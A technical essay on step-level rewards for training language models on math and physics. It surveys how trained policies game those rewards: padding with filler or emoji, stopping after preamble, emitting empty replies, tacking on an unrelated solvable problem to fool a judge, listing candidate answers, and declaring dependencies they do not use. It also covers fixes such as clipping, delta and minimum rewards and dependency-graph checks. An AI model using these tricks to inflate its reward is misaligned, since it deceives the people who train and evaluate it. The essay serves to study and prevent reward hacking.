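One output was supposed to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It opened with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.96 and 0.98 each although they contain no mathematics. Later steps were just an emoji or a single word and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. They still raised the total because no score was negative. The total reward was 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps.

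The training labels for the process reward model probably contributed. Gao and colleagues labelled a step as correct if another model, continuing from it, reached the right answer in at least one of eight attempts. An empty sentence barely changes the chance of success, so it tends to be labelled correct if the step before it was.

Labeling steps by whether they are true would not have solved this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides step labels into those that estimate a step's contribution to the final answer and those that record whether the step is correct. Both kinds would approve "The weight is 19.6 N" the third time it appears, because it is true and the model can still reach the right answer. To penalize the repetition, a label would have to measure how much a step adds to the steps before it.

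Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score r and removes anything above zero:

clipped reward = min(r − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, "Understand pattern" scores 0 instead of 0.98, and an emoji scores −0.70 instead of 0.20. Fluent filler therefore no longer raises the total, and poor filler lowers it.

Their other remedy, the delta mechanism, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets no reward because the final answer already provides a signal there. In a solution whose five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, the rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0. They add up to 0.98, the first step's score, whereas adding the original scores would give 4.78. The intermediate scores cancel however many steps the output contains, so padding cannot increase the total.

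The cancellation also limits where a designer can use the delta mechanism. PPO can credit each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. With delta rewards, this sum equals the step's own score plus the reward for the final answer, so the policy still gets feedback on every step. The GRPO examples in earlier sections give one number to a whole output, and with delta rewards that number would depend only on the first step and the final answer.

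| Reward | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 30.58 |
| Plus summed step scores (after one pass) | 11.16 |
| Plus clipped scores | 30.30 |
| Plus delta scores | 30.68 |
| Plus both mechanisms | 31.44 |

The two mechanisms prevented the damage but improved accuracy only slightly. Using each model's most likely output, combining them raised MATH accuracy over the final-answer reward by 0.2 to 0.9 points in five of six models and lowered it by 0.4 points in the sixth. When Gao and colleagues sampled outputs at random instead, the gains were often larger, for example 1.8 points for Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

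Simpler corrections failed. Standardizing the step scores only delayed the decline, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. Gao and colleagues also scored artificial solutions that contained repeated or meaningless steps. Many of these still scored higher than the original solution under a length penalty. Solutions that repeated the last sentence enough times scored higher than the original both under the length penalty and when scores were divided by the number of steps.

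If each step carries a fixed penalty, a filler step that scores 0.95 still raises the total score until the penalty reaches 0.95. With a penalty that large, a genuine step also adds almost nothing.

*HIPIF* (2026), a later method for training agents on long tasks, gives no positive step rewards, so an agent cannot earn anything by adding harmless actions. It penalizes only badly formatted output, repeated actions that produce the same result under one subgoal, and steps that feedback from the environment clearly identifies as errors. Mathematics and physics derivations rarely provide such clear feedback, so a designer would still need a judge to find the errors.

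### Thinking without solving

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, wrong or empty steps still earned small positive scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a process reward model that gave wrong steps negative scores. Summing these scores caused a different failure, in which the policy wrote preliminary thoughts and never attempted the solution.

The paper illustrates this with a nine-step output that ended in a wrong answer. The first three steps described how to approach the problem, and the other six tried to solve it. With summed scores, the three introductory steps got advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps got negative ones. The fourth step got −0.17, although the process reward model scored it favorably, because later steps contained mistakes. The update therefore made the introductory steps more likely and the solution steps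 less likely.

This reward encourages a weak policy to stop after general remarks about the problem, which are nearly certain to earn a positive score, while a calculation may earn a negative one. On the incline problem, the policy might state that forces act on the block and that energy is conserved without friction, then stop before calculating the normal force.

Training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

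Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that an output is worth only as much as its worst step. All steps up to the worst one receive its score, and later steps receive nothing. To implement this in existing training code, they multiply each step score rᵢ by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1, and lower-scoring steps get larger weights. As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring step. In the nine-step example, even with T = 1, every step gets a negative advantage, and the first mistake gets the largest reduction.

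The effect of padding depends on T. If a five-step solution has four steps that score 1 and one that scores 0, its weighted total at T = 1 is 0.60. Adding ten steps that score 1 raises the total to 0.84, much as it would raise an average. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used in training, the same ten steps add less than 0.001.

### Outputs with one step or none

The minimum stopped the early collapse, but two further failures appeared. One came from the baseline, the typical reward that training subtracts to judge whether an output did better or worse than expected. One version subtracted the average step reward once per step. If that average is 0.2, an output that earns 1 in total ends up with 0 if it has five steps and 0.8 if it has one. The policy learned to put everything into a single, extremely long step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline over tokens,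 using the maximum output length so that the number of steps no longer mattered.

In the other failure, the policy wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score. If the response is only that one sentence, the minimum step score is also high. This happened in every experiment that used only step scores, at about training step 270 in the run that Cheng and colleagues plot.

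They prevented it by adding a final-answer reward for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Final answer | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Minimum step score | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Minimum step score, with final answers for 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

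The step-based rewards also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as the final-answer reward in about 30% as many training steps. Two details weaken the comparison. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version of each model, so their results don't show the later collapse of the runs with step scores alone. The mixed reward's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5 and the other two rewards scored 60.0. Without AMC23, the mixed reward averages 46.0 and the other two average 45.4 and 45.3. On the other two models, the mixed reward still leads by about 2.5 points without AMC23.

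Even the mixed reward did not eliminate needless text. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores, training collapsed within five updates of the first long, highly repetitive outputs with correct final answers. They tried giving these outputs no credit for the answer, but the policy began repeating itself in ways their detector missed. The minimum removes the gain from extra correct text but does not penalize it.

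For sub-results, taking the minimum also has the same drawbacks as the veto described earlier. One wrong step cancels the credit for all the correct ones, and the policy can avoid that loss by stopping early.

### Averages and division by the number of steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, tested rewards that take the number of steps into account. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a language model that judged each step and then the whole solution. One of their rewards was

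0.4 × share of steps judged correct + 0.6 × verdict on the whole solution

where the verdict is 1 or 0. For the incline's partial solution, adding ten easy facts raises this reward from 0.24 to 0.35. A failed solution can never earn more than 0.4, so it stays below any solution that the judge accepts. But when every output in a group fails, the difference between 0.24 and 0.35 decides which one the update favours.

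During training, the policy split simple operations into more and more steps, and its reward rose with the step count. Of the four rewards compared on test problems, this one performed worst.

In their example, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, with the same correct answer. The longer solution begins with remarks such as "we need to understand the problem" and takes three steps to convert one number. It also mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and later discards it. If the judge marks that step wrong, the mistake lowers the reward by about 0.01 in a 39-step solution and 0.02 in a 19-step one.

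A second reward, Selective Advantage, also encouraged longer solutions, though it didn't use an average. It computes an advantage from the verdict on the whole solution, then sets it to zero for correct steps in failed solutions and for wrong steps in successful ones. Good work that precedes a mistake is therefore not penalized, but neither is padding, and a needless correct step still becomes more likely when the solution succeeds. Rahman and colleagues add that the judge found few errors in very long solutions, so the method zeroed few advantages in practice.

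A third reward gave each correct step 1/K and each wrong step −1/K, where K is the number of steps. Every fully correct solution therefore earned 1 in total, but the policy still learned to do the opposite of padding and put whole solutions into a single step.

This happens because the method standardizes each step reward against all the steps in the group, not against the totals for whole solutions. Suppose all eight outputs in a group are correct, seven with five steps and one with a single step. The group then contains 35 rewards of 0.2 and one reward of 1, with a mean of 0.22. The single step gets an advantage of +5.92, while each of the other steps gets −0.17. Since a step also receives the advantages of the steps after it, the first step of each five-step solution gets −0.85, and the update discourages seven correct solutions because they are split into more steps.

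Rahman and colleagues observed these last two failures in versions without step penalties. With PRM-CoT, their judge that explains its verdict on each step, Selective Advantage reached an average accuracy of 44.0% on three benchmarks and the method based on 1/K reached 41.2%, presumably both with the penalties. Using only the judge's overall verdict gave 41.1%, about three points below Selective Advantage and almost the same as the 1/K method.

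Policies could also exploit the overall verdict with a cruder form of padding. After a failed attempt at the real problem, they added an unrelated one that they could solve. In one case, the correct answer to a question about walking speed was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a matrix by a number, and the judge evaluated the matrix problem and gave full marks. With two of the judges, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by requiring exactly one answer field and one boxed expression, with no text after the answer.

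### Fixed step boundaries and informative claims

A policy can gain reward by splitting or merging steps because it decides where each step begins. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own method, which finds steps by looking for labels such as "Step 1" that the policy writes. A policy can divide a large step into many small ones to increase the amount of rewarded text. The method reduces this incentive by shortening the rewarded part of the output, and cutting it by the length of the problem statement worked best. This may offset one restatement of the problem, but the paper calls for a more principled solution.

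A designer can instead set step boundaries independently of the policy's labels. Liu and colleagues describe process reward models that merge neighbouring steps or divide the text according to the model's confidence. If such a method reliably groups "the weight is 19.6 N" with "the normal force is 17.0 N", splitting them no longer earns extra credit. Restating the problem might still count as a separate step. Grading against a fixed list of reference sub-results prevents either kind of padding from earning credit, as long as the list contains no trivial entries.

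Work on factuality scoring suggests another filter. A common way to score a factual text is to divide it into small claims and calculate the share that are true. If a biography has six true claims out of ten, adding ten obvious ones, such as that its subject was a person, raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8. *Core* (Jiang et al., 2024) addresses this by counting only distinct and informative claims. It is an evaluation method, so it does not show how a policy would respond to being trained against the filter.

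Such a filter would remove the four restated facts and the three unit conversions from the fifteen incline steps, so the average would cover the remaining eight. It would keep the weight, its component along the slope and the net force, because each is a new result. A policy could still pad with the momentum and sliding time from the earlier example, since both are distinct and informative.

### Checks, explanations and written-out algebra

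Much honest work is also not needed to reach the answer. After finding a compression of 0.358 m, a careful student might check it against the three energies from the earlier energy solution, which leave 32.0 J for the spring. A spring compressed by 0.358 m stores the same 32.0 J. These four steps don't change the answer, but they make it more trustworthy.

Summing the credit for correct steps rewards the check, but it gives the same credit for four restatements of the mass. F1 and a per-step penalty both lower the score for including the check. A filter for distinct claims might drop the final energy value because it repeats the previous one, even though the check is meant to show that the two agree. This does little harm if the filter only withholds credit, because the policy still benefits from checking its work whenever that makes a correct final answer more likely.

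Using the minimum step score also neither rewards nor penalises the check, but only if the judge is reliable. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps. A correct five-step solution then has a 90% chance of having no steps rejected, and adding the four-step check lowers that chance to 83%. If the final answer and the minimum carry equal weight, the check increases the expected reward only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about seven percentage points. Clipping also discourages the check, though a single wrong rejection lowers the reward less when the other steps keep their scores.

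A check that finds a mistake does even worse. If an output corrects its normal force from 19.6 N to 17.0 N, the wrong step remains in the text and sets the minimum, so the output scores no better than one that never corrected the error. Cheng and colleagues note that patterns such as verification and backtracking can improve reasoning. To preserve them, a designer could apply the minimum only to a final written solution, or have the judge ignore steps that the output explicitly withdraws.

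Explanations are different because they may help a reader without helping the policy solve anything. "The slope carries only part of the weight, so the normal force is less than 19.6 N" adds no new result, but a student might need it. There is no reason for a physics reward to credit or penalize this sentence. If a developer wants clear explanations, scoring clarity separately would be safer than counting the sentence as a correct step.

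Written-out algebra is the hardest to classify. Writing down the net force of 6.41 N may help the policy get the acceleration right, because each later token depends on the text so far, so a penalty that pushes the policy to combine these lines could cause mistakes. To a judge that examines one step at a time, the conversion of the speed to 20.4 km/h looks similar, since both lines are true and neither is on the reference list. However, the solution uses the net force to calculate the acceleration but never uses the speed in km/h.

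## Claims the solution never uses and claims that contradict each other

A reward can give credit only for claims that the final answer depends on. In the incline problem, it would credit the net force, which the solution needs, but not the speed in km/h, which it doesn't. Padding and lists of candidates would then earn nothing, so the reward wouldn't need to penalize them. However, the reward needs a map of which claims are derived from which, and a policy trained on this reward scores higher by making its claims look more connected than they are.

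### Walking back from the final answer

A solution uses a claim if a chain of stated steps leads from that claim to the final answer. If no such chain exists, the claim is unused, whether or not it is true. The test has four steps:

1. Collect the output's claims, each with its quantity, value and unit.
2. For each claim, record its parents, the earlier claims from which the output calculates it.
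3. Mark the committed final answer, then its parents, then their parents, until only the given data remain.
4. Compare the marked claims with the reference list and pay for the matches.

The claims and their links form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. The reward is the share of reference results that match at least one marked claim.

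In the correct solution, the compression is derived from the speed, the speed from the acceleration, and so on back to the normal force, so all five claims are marked and the reward is 1.0. The list of 15 candidates has no arrows between claims, so the walk stops at the compression the policy commits to. The list earns 0.2 if that compression is 0.358 m and nothing otherwise. Adding the list to an honest attempt doesn't change its reward, so even if a longer list never scores lower, a policy no longer has a reason to write one.

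The coherent solution with one early mistake still scores 0 because none of its five claims matches the reference, even though the walk marks all of them. The test separates connected work from unconnected work, but it doesn't detect that four of the five steps were sound.

The checker must take the arrows between values from the policy's output. The 15 values happen to form three consistent chains. In one, a normal force of 19.6 N gives a friction of 3.92 N, an acceleration of 2.94 m/s², a speed of 5.42 m/s and a compression of 0.343 m. If the checker drew an arrow wherever the arithmetic fits, it would turn the list into three complete derivations that the policy never wrote. The walk would still mark only the chain behind the committed answer, so a policy that commits at random would average 1/3.

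Unused claims are common in correct solutions. In *DAG-MATH*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) prompted models to write each step of a solution with a justification, its parent steps and a conclusion. They call an output logically closed if every step except the final answer is used in a later step. On the AIME 2025 problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 52.4% of attempts, but only 17.0% of attempts were both correct and closed. With its thinking mode on, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%.

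About two thirds of the model's correct outputs without thinking contained at least one unused claim. A reward that gave no credit to any solution with an unused claim would therefore reject most of them. Withholding credit only for the unused claims would not lower these solutions' rewards.

### The graph of the reference solution

In *PRISM-Physics*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) build the graph from the reference solution instead of the submission. Their benchmark, which appeared at ICLR 2026, takes its problems from a book of qualifying questions for physics PhD students. A language model rewrites each worked solution as a DAG of formulas, with an arrow from each formula to those derived from it. The model removes redundant algebra, and every remaining formula must have a path to a final answer.

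To score a submission, a program extracts its formulas and compares each with every formula in the reference. A match earns credit for that reference formula and for all its ancestors, the formulas from which the reference solution derives it, even if the submission doesn't contain them. If F is the set of reference formulas and M the set of matched ones, then

score = (number of formulas in M or among the ancestors of M) / (number of formulas in F)

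The reasoning is that a student who reaches a late formula must have worked through the earlier ones, perhaps without writing them down. Requiring a match for every formula would penalize students who skip lines or take another route. Crediting everything before a match would include lines on unrelated branches of the solution.

Zhao and colleagues prove that only their rule meets three conditions: matched formulas earn credit, the earlier formulas that any credited formula depends on also earn credit, and no other formulas do. This follows almost directly from the conditions, which assume that a match justifies credit for the earlier steps. That assumption is reasonable for a student's solution but not for a list of guesses.

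The matcher uses fixed rules, so persuasive text can't influence it, though it can influence a language model. The matcher first replaces constants and given values with a standard form, so that Coulomb's law written with k matches the version written with 1/(4πε₀). It then picks one variable at random, gives the others random values between 2 and 20, solves both equations for the chosen variable and compares the solutions to within one part in a million. It runs up to 40 such trials and accepts the pair if at least ten produce solutions and the solutions never disagree. It misses some correct work, such as formulas that are equivalent only in the context of the problem, and it parses some vector and integral notation incorrectly.

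Two physics experts also marked 70 solutions by DeepSeek-V3. The rank correlations with their marks, on a scale from −1 to 1, were modest: 0.346 for the PRISM score, 0.294 for a language model judge and 0.213 for an older step-scoring method. Zhao and colleagues test whether each correlation differs from zero but not whether they differ from one another, so the PRISM score's lead over the judge may be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3 had also never trained against the score, and the agreement may not hold for a model that has. Wang and colleagues' recall measure agreed well with human marks on fixed outputs but then failed in training.

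### Ancestor credit as a training reward

Zhao and colleagues suggest that step scores could guide reinforcement learning and plan to study this, but they report no training run. The analysis below therefore considers a use of the score that they have not tested.

The score doesn't penalize unmatched formulas, so adding a guess never lowers it, as with recall. Ancestor credit also makes some guesses worth far more. If the reference formulas are the five incline values, a guess that happens to match the speed earns 4 marks out of 5, because the acceleration, friction and normal force are its ancestors. An output that finds the first two results without guessing and then gets stuck earns 2.

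Under recall, most of the credit from a list comes from the early steps, which have few candidates. Ancestor credit instead encourages listing candidates for the end of the solution. In the earlier example with three plausible formulas per step, a list of all 243 candidate compressions would earn full marks on its own. The strict tolerance offers little protection if the problem asks for three significant figures, because 900 numbers cover every possible answer from 1.00 to 9.99.

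The complete sample problem printed in *PRISM-Physics* has the same weakness. The task is to find the charge density behind an electric field and then the total charge, and the reference graph has 24 formulas. The last is Q = 0, and the other 23 are all its ancestors, so an output of only "Q = 0" would score 24 out of 24. Even the instruction on how to format the answer reveals the answer.

Nine of the 24 formulas have no parents. They include Gauss's law, the field given in the question and several standard integrals. A policy could copy out these nine without combining any of them and score 9/24. A correct calculation of the field's divergence, which is real progress, also covers nine formulas.

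The rule that every formula must lead to an answer doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the reference solution, not the submission. It does keep trivial restatements and dead ends off the list of formulas that earn credit, so a submission can't gain points by matching the padding in a wordy textbook solution.

Ancestor credit's one clear advantage over recall is that it is fair to solutions that take other routes. The energy solution to the incline problem reaches the right compression, so ancestor credit raises its score from 0.6 to 1.0. A designer could keep this advantage and exclude bare guesses by granting ancestor credit only if the submission itself derives the matched result from the given data through valid steps, as the energy solution does.

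### Follow-through credit

Examiners who give follow-through credit judge each step by what the student had at that point. A program can do the same by recalculating each step from the policy's own earlier values and crediting the step if the result agrees. Applied to the solution with one early mistake, this gives:

| Quantity | Stated value | Recalculated from the output's own values | Credit |
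|---|---|---|---|
| Normal force (N) | 9.8 | 2.0 × 9.8 × cos 30° = 17.0 | No |
| Friction (N) | 1.96 | 0.20 × 9.8 = 1.96 | Yes |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 3.92 | (9.8 − 1.96) / 2.0 = 3.92 | Yes |
| Speed (m/s) | 6.26 | √(2 × 3.92 × 5.0) = 6.26 | Yes |
| Compression (m) | 0.396 | 6.26 × √(2.0/500) = 0.396 | Yes |

The solution earns 4 out of 5, whereas every earlier formula gave it zero or a negative score. The list of candidates earns zero because none of its entries includes the values used to calculate it.

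The next table compares the rules. The walk-back test and ancestor credit work as described above, and follow-through credits a result only if the answer states its derivation.

| Output | Recall | Walk back from answer | Ancestor credit | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Energy solution | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Three right results, then a wrong formula for speed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
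| Solution with one early mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| List of 15, committed to 0.358 m | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "The speed is 5.66 m/s" and nothing else | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

*PhysReason* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a partial form of follow-through. Its scoring method is the older step-scoring method in the comparison with human marks. The benchmark has 1,200 physics problems whose solutions average 8.1 steps. A language model finds the part of an output that corresponds to each reference step, and the step earns half a mark for the right formula and half for the right value. The score is the average over all steps.

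The solution with one early mistake would score 0.4 under this rule, because four of its formulas are right and all its values are wrong. But an output that listed the five correct formulas and calculated nothing would score 0.5. Giving half marks for formulas therefore rewards enumeration again, and language models are well suited to listing formulas because they are trained on many textbooks.

The method also located the first wrong step 97% to 98% of the time on 1,000 solutions marked by hand, while models asked directly found it 33% to 38% of the time. This helps with follow-through, which has to separate the step that went wrong from those that inherited the error. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculates how long a line of children takes to cross a road but leaves out the length of the line. The method labels that step as wrong and the next one as inheriting its error.

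A policy can also exploit follow-through credit. If it doesn't know how to find the normal force, it could set the force to zero, which removes friction from the problem, and then collect credit for four easier steps. It would still have to know those four formulas, so this is much closer to honest partial work than listing candidate results is. A designer could withhold credit for any step that an earlier error has made trivial.

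The program also needs the right formula for each step. The reference solution supplies the formulas for its own approach, but checking a different approach requires either a more general physics checker or a language model as judge.

### How well models find the links

All of these tests need the links between claims, which the output may not state. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find these links. It defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The table gives results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and for MATH. Precision is the share of reported links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the model reported.

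| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 89.3 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 97.6 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 94.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 |

The correct links came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with its links in four, usually because it had listed an unnecessary premise. These models are from 2024, so current ones may do better.

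Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall more important, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to verify, while an extra one does little harm. In the walk-back test, a missing link cuts off everything upstream of it. If a checker misses each link independently with probability 0.1, the correct incline solution earns 0.82 on average instead of 1.0, and a correct chain of 20 steps earns 0.44. Real solutions often have more than one path between two claims, which reduces the loss.

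Extra links matter more in a reward than in verification, because a false link can make an unused claim look used. Some extra links are harmless. When the researchers asked about each pair of steps separately, models often reported indirect premises, such as the normal force as a premise of the acceleration. Walking back from the acceleration would have reached the normal force through the friction anyway.

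The paper uses the term "accumulation error" for the kind of step that follow-through should credit, one that is valid in itself but rests on a wrong premise. Models had great difficulty recognizing these errors. On incorrect GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o identified 13% of them when it read the whole solution and 45% when it read only the premises it had found for each step. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 12% and 58%. These results are a reason not to leave follow-through to a model judge. A program that recalculates the numbers would do much better on the incline problem.

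Tests with planted mistakes can overstate such a judge's accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-4o using its own premises classified 87% of steps correctly in solutions where it had also planted the error, and 65% in solutions that had gone wrong naturally.

Later methods give stricter instructions to the model that draws the graph. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses an outside model and requires each step's dependencies to be minimal, meaning that the step could not be derived if any one of them were removed. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) has GPT-5 explain why each premise is necessary. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) asks the model to rate its confidence in each link, with lower ratings for links the text only implies, and drops links rated below 0.3. A reward could use these ratings to give less credit to a claim connected only by a low-confidence link.

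### Citations that do no work

If the walk back gives credit for connected claims, a policy can learn to declare connections it doesn't use. It could write "using the weight of 19.6 N and the sliding time of 1.77 s, the speed is 5.66 m/s" and still calculate the speed from the acceleration. This works best if the policy declares its own links. In *DAG-MATH* the solving models declared their own links, and the measured share of closed outputs hardly changed when other models drew the graphs, but none of those models was rewarded for declaring extra links.

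Changing a cited value is a better test of whether a step uses it than reading the citation. Suppose a checker replaces the normal force of 17.0 N with 20.0 N and recalculates. The friction should change from 3.39 N to 4.0 N. If it doesn't, the step cites the normal force without using it. A program can run this test on any step with an explicit equation. The test also exposes tricks such as adding the sliding time and then subtracting it again, because changing the time doesn't change the result.

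When steps are in ordinary prose, the checker has to change the value and have the model write the rest again. Nakamura (2026) did this with 50 synthetic logic puzzles in *Interventional Grounding Audits*. A typical premise is that every member of one invented category belongs to another. He replaced the category in one premise with a new word, ran GPT-4o again and recorded which conclusions changed. He also reworded premises without changing their meaning, to separate real dependence on a premise from sensitivity to its wording.

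The links found this way had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.82 against the known proofs. In 30 cases, a step cited a premise but stayed the same when that premise changed. These steps may still have depended on the premises they cited, because the main version of the test can't detect dependence on premises that introduce an individual, such as "Alex is a wumpus". All the real links it missed were of this kind.

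Random variation causes errors in the other direction. Of the 39 false links, 36 arose because GPT-4o happened to write something different on the second run. Repeating each run would reduce these errors but require more compute. With 16 outputs per problem and five claims in each, even one rerun per claim means 80 extra continuations for every problem at every update.

Altering values can't expose an unnecessary step if the solution uses its result. A policy could calculate the block's momentum from the acceleration and distance, then divide by the mass to get the speed. Changing the momentum would then change the speed. A minimality rule would flag the momentum as unnecessary because the speed follows from the acceleration without it. The extra step earns credit only if the momentum is on the reference list, so leaving trivial entries off the list removes most of the incentive to add the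 step.

These tests also apply only to the written derivation. A model might guess an answer while reasoning and then write a valid derivation to fit it. That derivation would pass, and probably should, because it solves the problem regardless of how the model arrived at it.

### Finding contradictions

Contradictory claims can also be a sign that a response is listing candidates. The simplest contradiction is giving one symbol two different values. Requiring a committed value prevents this kind of hedging, but a model can get around this check too by renaming one of the values.

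Checking the equations for consistency exposes the renaming if both names are treated as the same force. If the output also gives a friction force of 3.39 N and a coefficient of 0.20, the force must be about 17.0 N. The equations then cannot all be true, even though no symbol has two values.

Checking units can also catch errors. If a policy omits the square root and calculates the compression as speed × m/k, the result is in metre-seconds, so it can't be a length. Checking units would not catch sin 30° in place of cos 30°, because both are pure numbers.

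*VeriCoT* (2025) applies a formal version of the joint check to verbal reasoning. It translates each step into logic and tests whether the earlier statements imply or contradict it. If they do neither, a language model proposes premises that would support the step, and the system keeps those that are consistent with what came before. Adding premises suits ordinary reasoning, where people leave obvious facts unstated. If the method were used in a reward, it could help a guess get credit, because the checker would supply the missing argument.

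Checking physics solutions for contradictions also requires a tolerance for rounding. The correct incline solution gives a normal force of 17.0 N and a friction force of 3.39 N, but 0.20 × 17.0 is 3.40. A solver that treated these rounded numbers as exact would wrongly find a contradiction.

Reference solutions can also contradict themselves, as the *PRISM-Physics* sample does. It gives the field as A e^(−br)/r, and formula 10 correctly derives a divergence of A e^(−br)/r² − A b e^(−br)/r. Formula 12 then gives the divergence as −A b e^(−br)/r² + 4πAδ(r), which would be right for a field with 1/r² in place of 1/r. The two expressions differ by a factor of length, so a unit check would have caught the mistake. A policy that found the right charge density for the stated field wouldn't match the reference answer. Running these checks on the reference solutions before training would take little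 compute, and the policy can't influence the result.

However, a mistake that is carried through consistently passes all of these checks. For example, the solution that uses sin 30° for the normal force contains no contradictions.

### What a contradiction should cost

A reward can deduct points for each conflicting value, give no credit for the claims that conflict, or give the whole output no credit. The table applies each penalty to plain recall for two outputs. The first is the correct incline solution with a stray normal force of 19.6 N that is never retracted, and the second is the 15-item list.

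| Sanction | Correct solution with one stray value | List of 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fine of 0.1 for each rival value | 0.9 | 0 |
| Void the conflicting claims | 0.8 | 0 |
| Void all credit | 0 | 0 |

The penalty of 0.1 is half the value of one result, so like the earlier penalty of c = 1, it removes any average gain from adding a second candidate. With a smaller penalty, some hedges would still raise the average score. Giving no credit for conflicting claims requires no such calculation, because adding a conflicting value can only lose the model credit for that quantity.

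Voiding is less fair when the conflicting claims are about different quantities. If an output gives the correct normal force but, through an arithmetic slip, the wrong friction, 3.93 N, voiding both claims removes credit for a correct result. Follow-through would keep the credit for the normal force, because only the friction doesn't follow from its inputs.

Voiding all credit when any two claims conflict is the option most vulnerable to checker errors, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of claims. An output with 20 claims has 190 pairs. If the checker wrongly reports a conflict in one pair out of a thousand, about 17% of correct 20-claim solutions lose all credit. If the checker voids only the two claims involved, each claim has about a 2% chance of losing its credit.

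*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* instructs one of its judges to grade solutions from 1 to 5 and to give internally inconsistent work a 1, the same grade as nonsense and unreadable text. The judge is also supposed to reward consistent units and sound reasoning that departs from the reference. Under these instructions, a judge could give a 1 to a good solution with one stray value, though it could also treat the stray value as a minor mistake.

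Each of these penalties also discourages a policy from reporting a failed check. If an energy calculation gives 0.443 m and a force calculation gives 0.358 m, the policy keeps more credit by leaving out the energy calculation than by writing that the two disagree. Exempting disagreements that the policy itself reports would remove this incentive, though the policy would still have to commit to one of the values.

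### Contradictions in honest work

Good solutions often contain statements that can't all be true together, such as the earlier correction from 19.6 N to 17.0 N. Solutions that consider separate cases can look similar. For example, a careful solver might check whether the block slides. If it stays at rest, friction must balance the 9.8 N pulling it down the slope, but if it slides, friction is 3.39 N. These values conflict only if both cases hold at once.

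A proof by contradiction needs a conflict between claims. The solver supposes that the block stays at rest, finds that this requires 9.8 N of friction, notes that the surface can supply at most 3.39 N (assuming the same coefficient of friction applies to a block at rest), and concludes that the block slides. This argument is valid but depends on a false assumption, so a judge that marks each claim as true or false would penalize it.

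Approximations can also look like contradictions. An output may ignore friction to get an upper limit of 0.443 m for the compression, then include friction and get 0.358 m. Another may use g = 10 m/s² for a quick estimate and get a normal force of 17.3 N, which a check with a 1% tolerance would count as contradicting 17.0 N.

A checker can avoid most of these false alarms by recording the assumptions behind each claim and comparing only claims that share them. But a policy could then hedge by presenting its guesses as cases, such as "if the normal force is 19.6 N, the compression is 0.343 m; if it is 17.0 N, 0.358 m". The walk-back test limits this hedging because the final answer can come from only one of these cases. The others get no credit unless the output uses them, for example by ruling one out to show that another must hold.

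### Attempts that never reach an answer

Working back through a solution requires a final answer to start from, and on hard problems many outputs have none. The model may run out of space or stop when it gets stuck. If these outputs get no credit, an attempt with three correct results scores the same as an empty one, and the reward loses much of the signal that partial credit was meant to provide.

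Alternatively, the grader can work forward from the given data and credit any reference result that the output derives through valid steps. The unfinished attempt then still scores 0.6. But this rule also credits separate short derivations that the policy never combines, such as the nine parentless formulas in the *PRISM-Physics* sample.

A stricter rule starts the walk from the claim with the longest chain of valid steps behind it. In the unfinished incline attempt, that claim is the acceleration, and walking back from it reaches the friction and the normal force, so the reward is again 0.6. In the *PRISM-Physics* sample, an attempt that stops after calculating the divergence still earns 9/24, while the nine separate formulas earn only 1/24.

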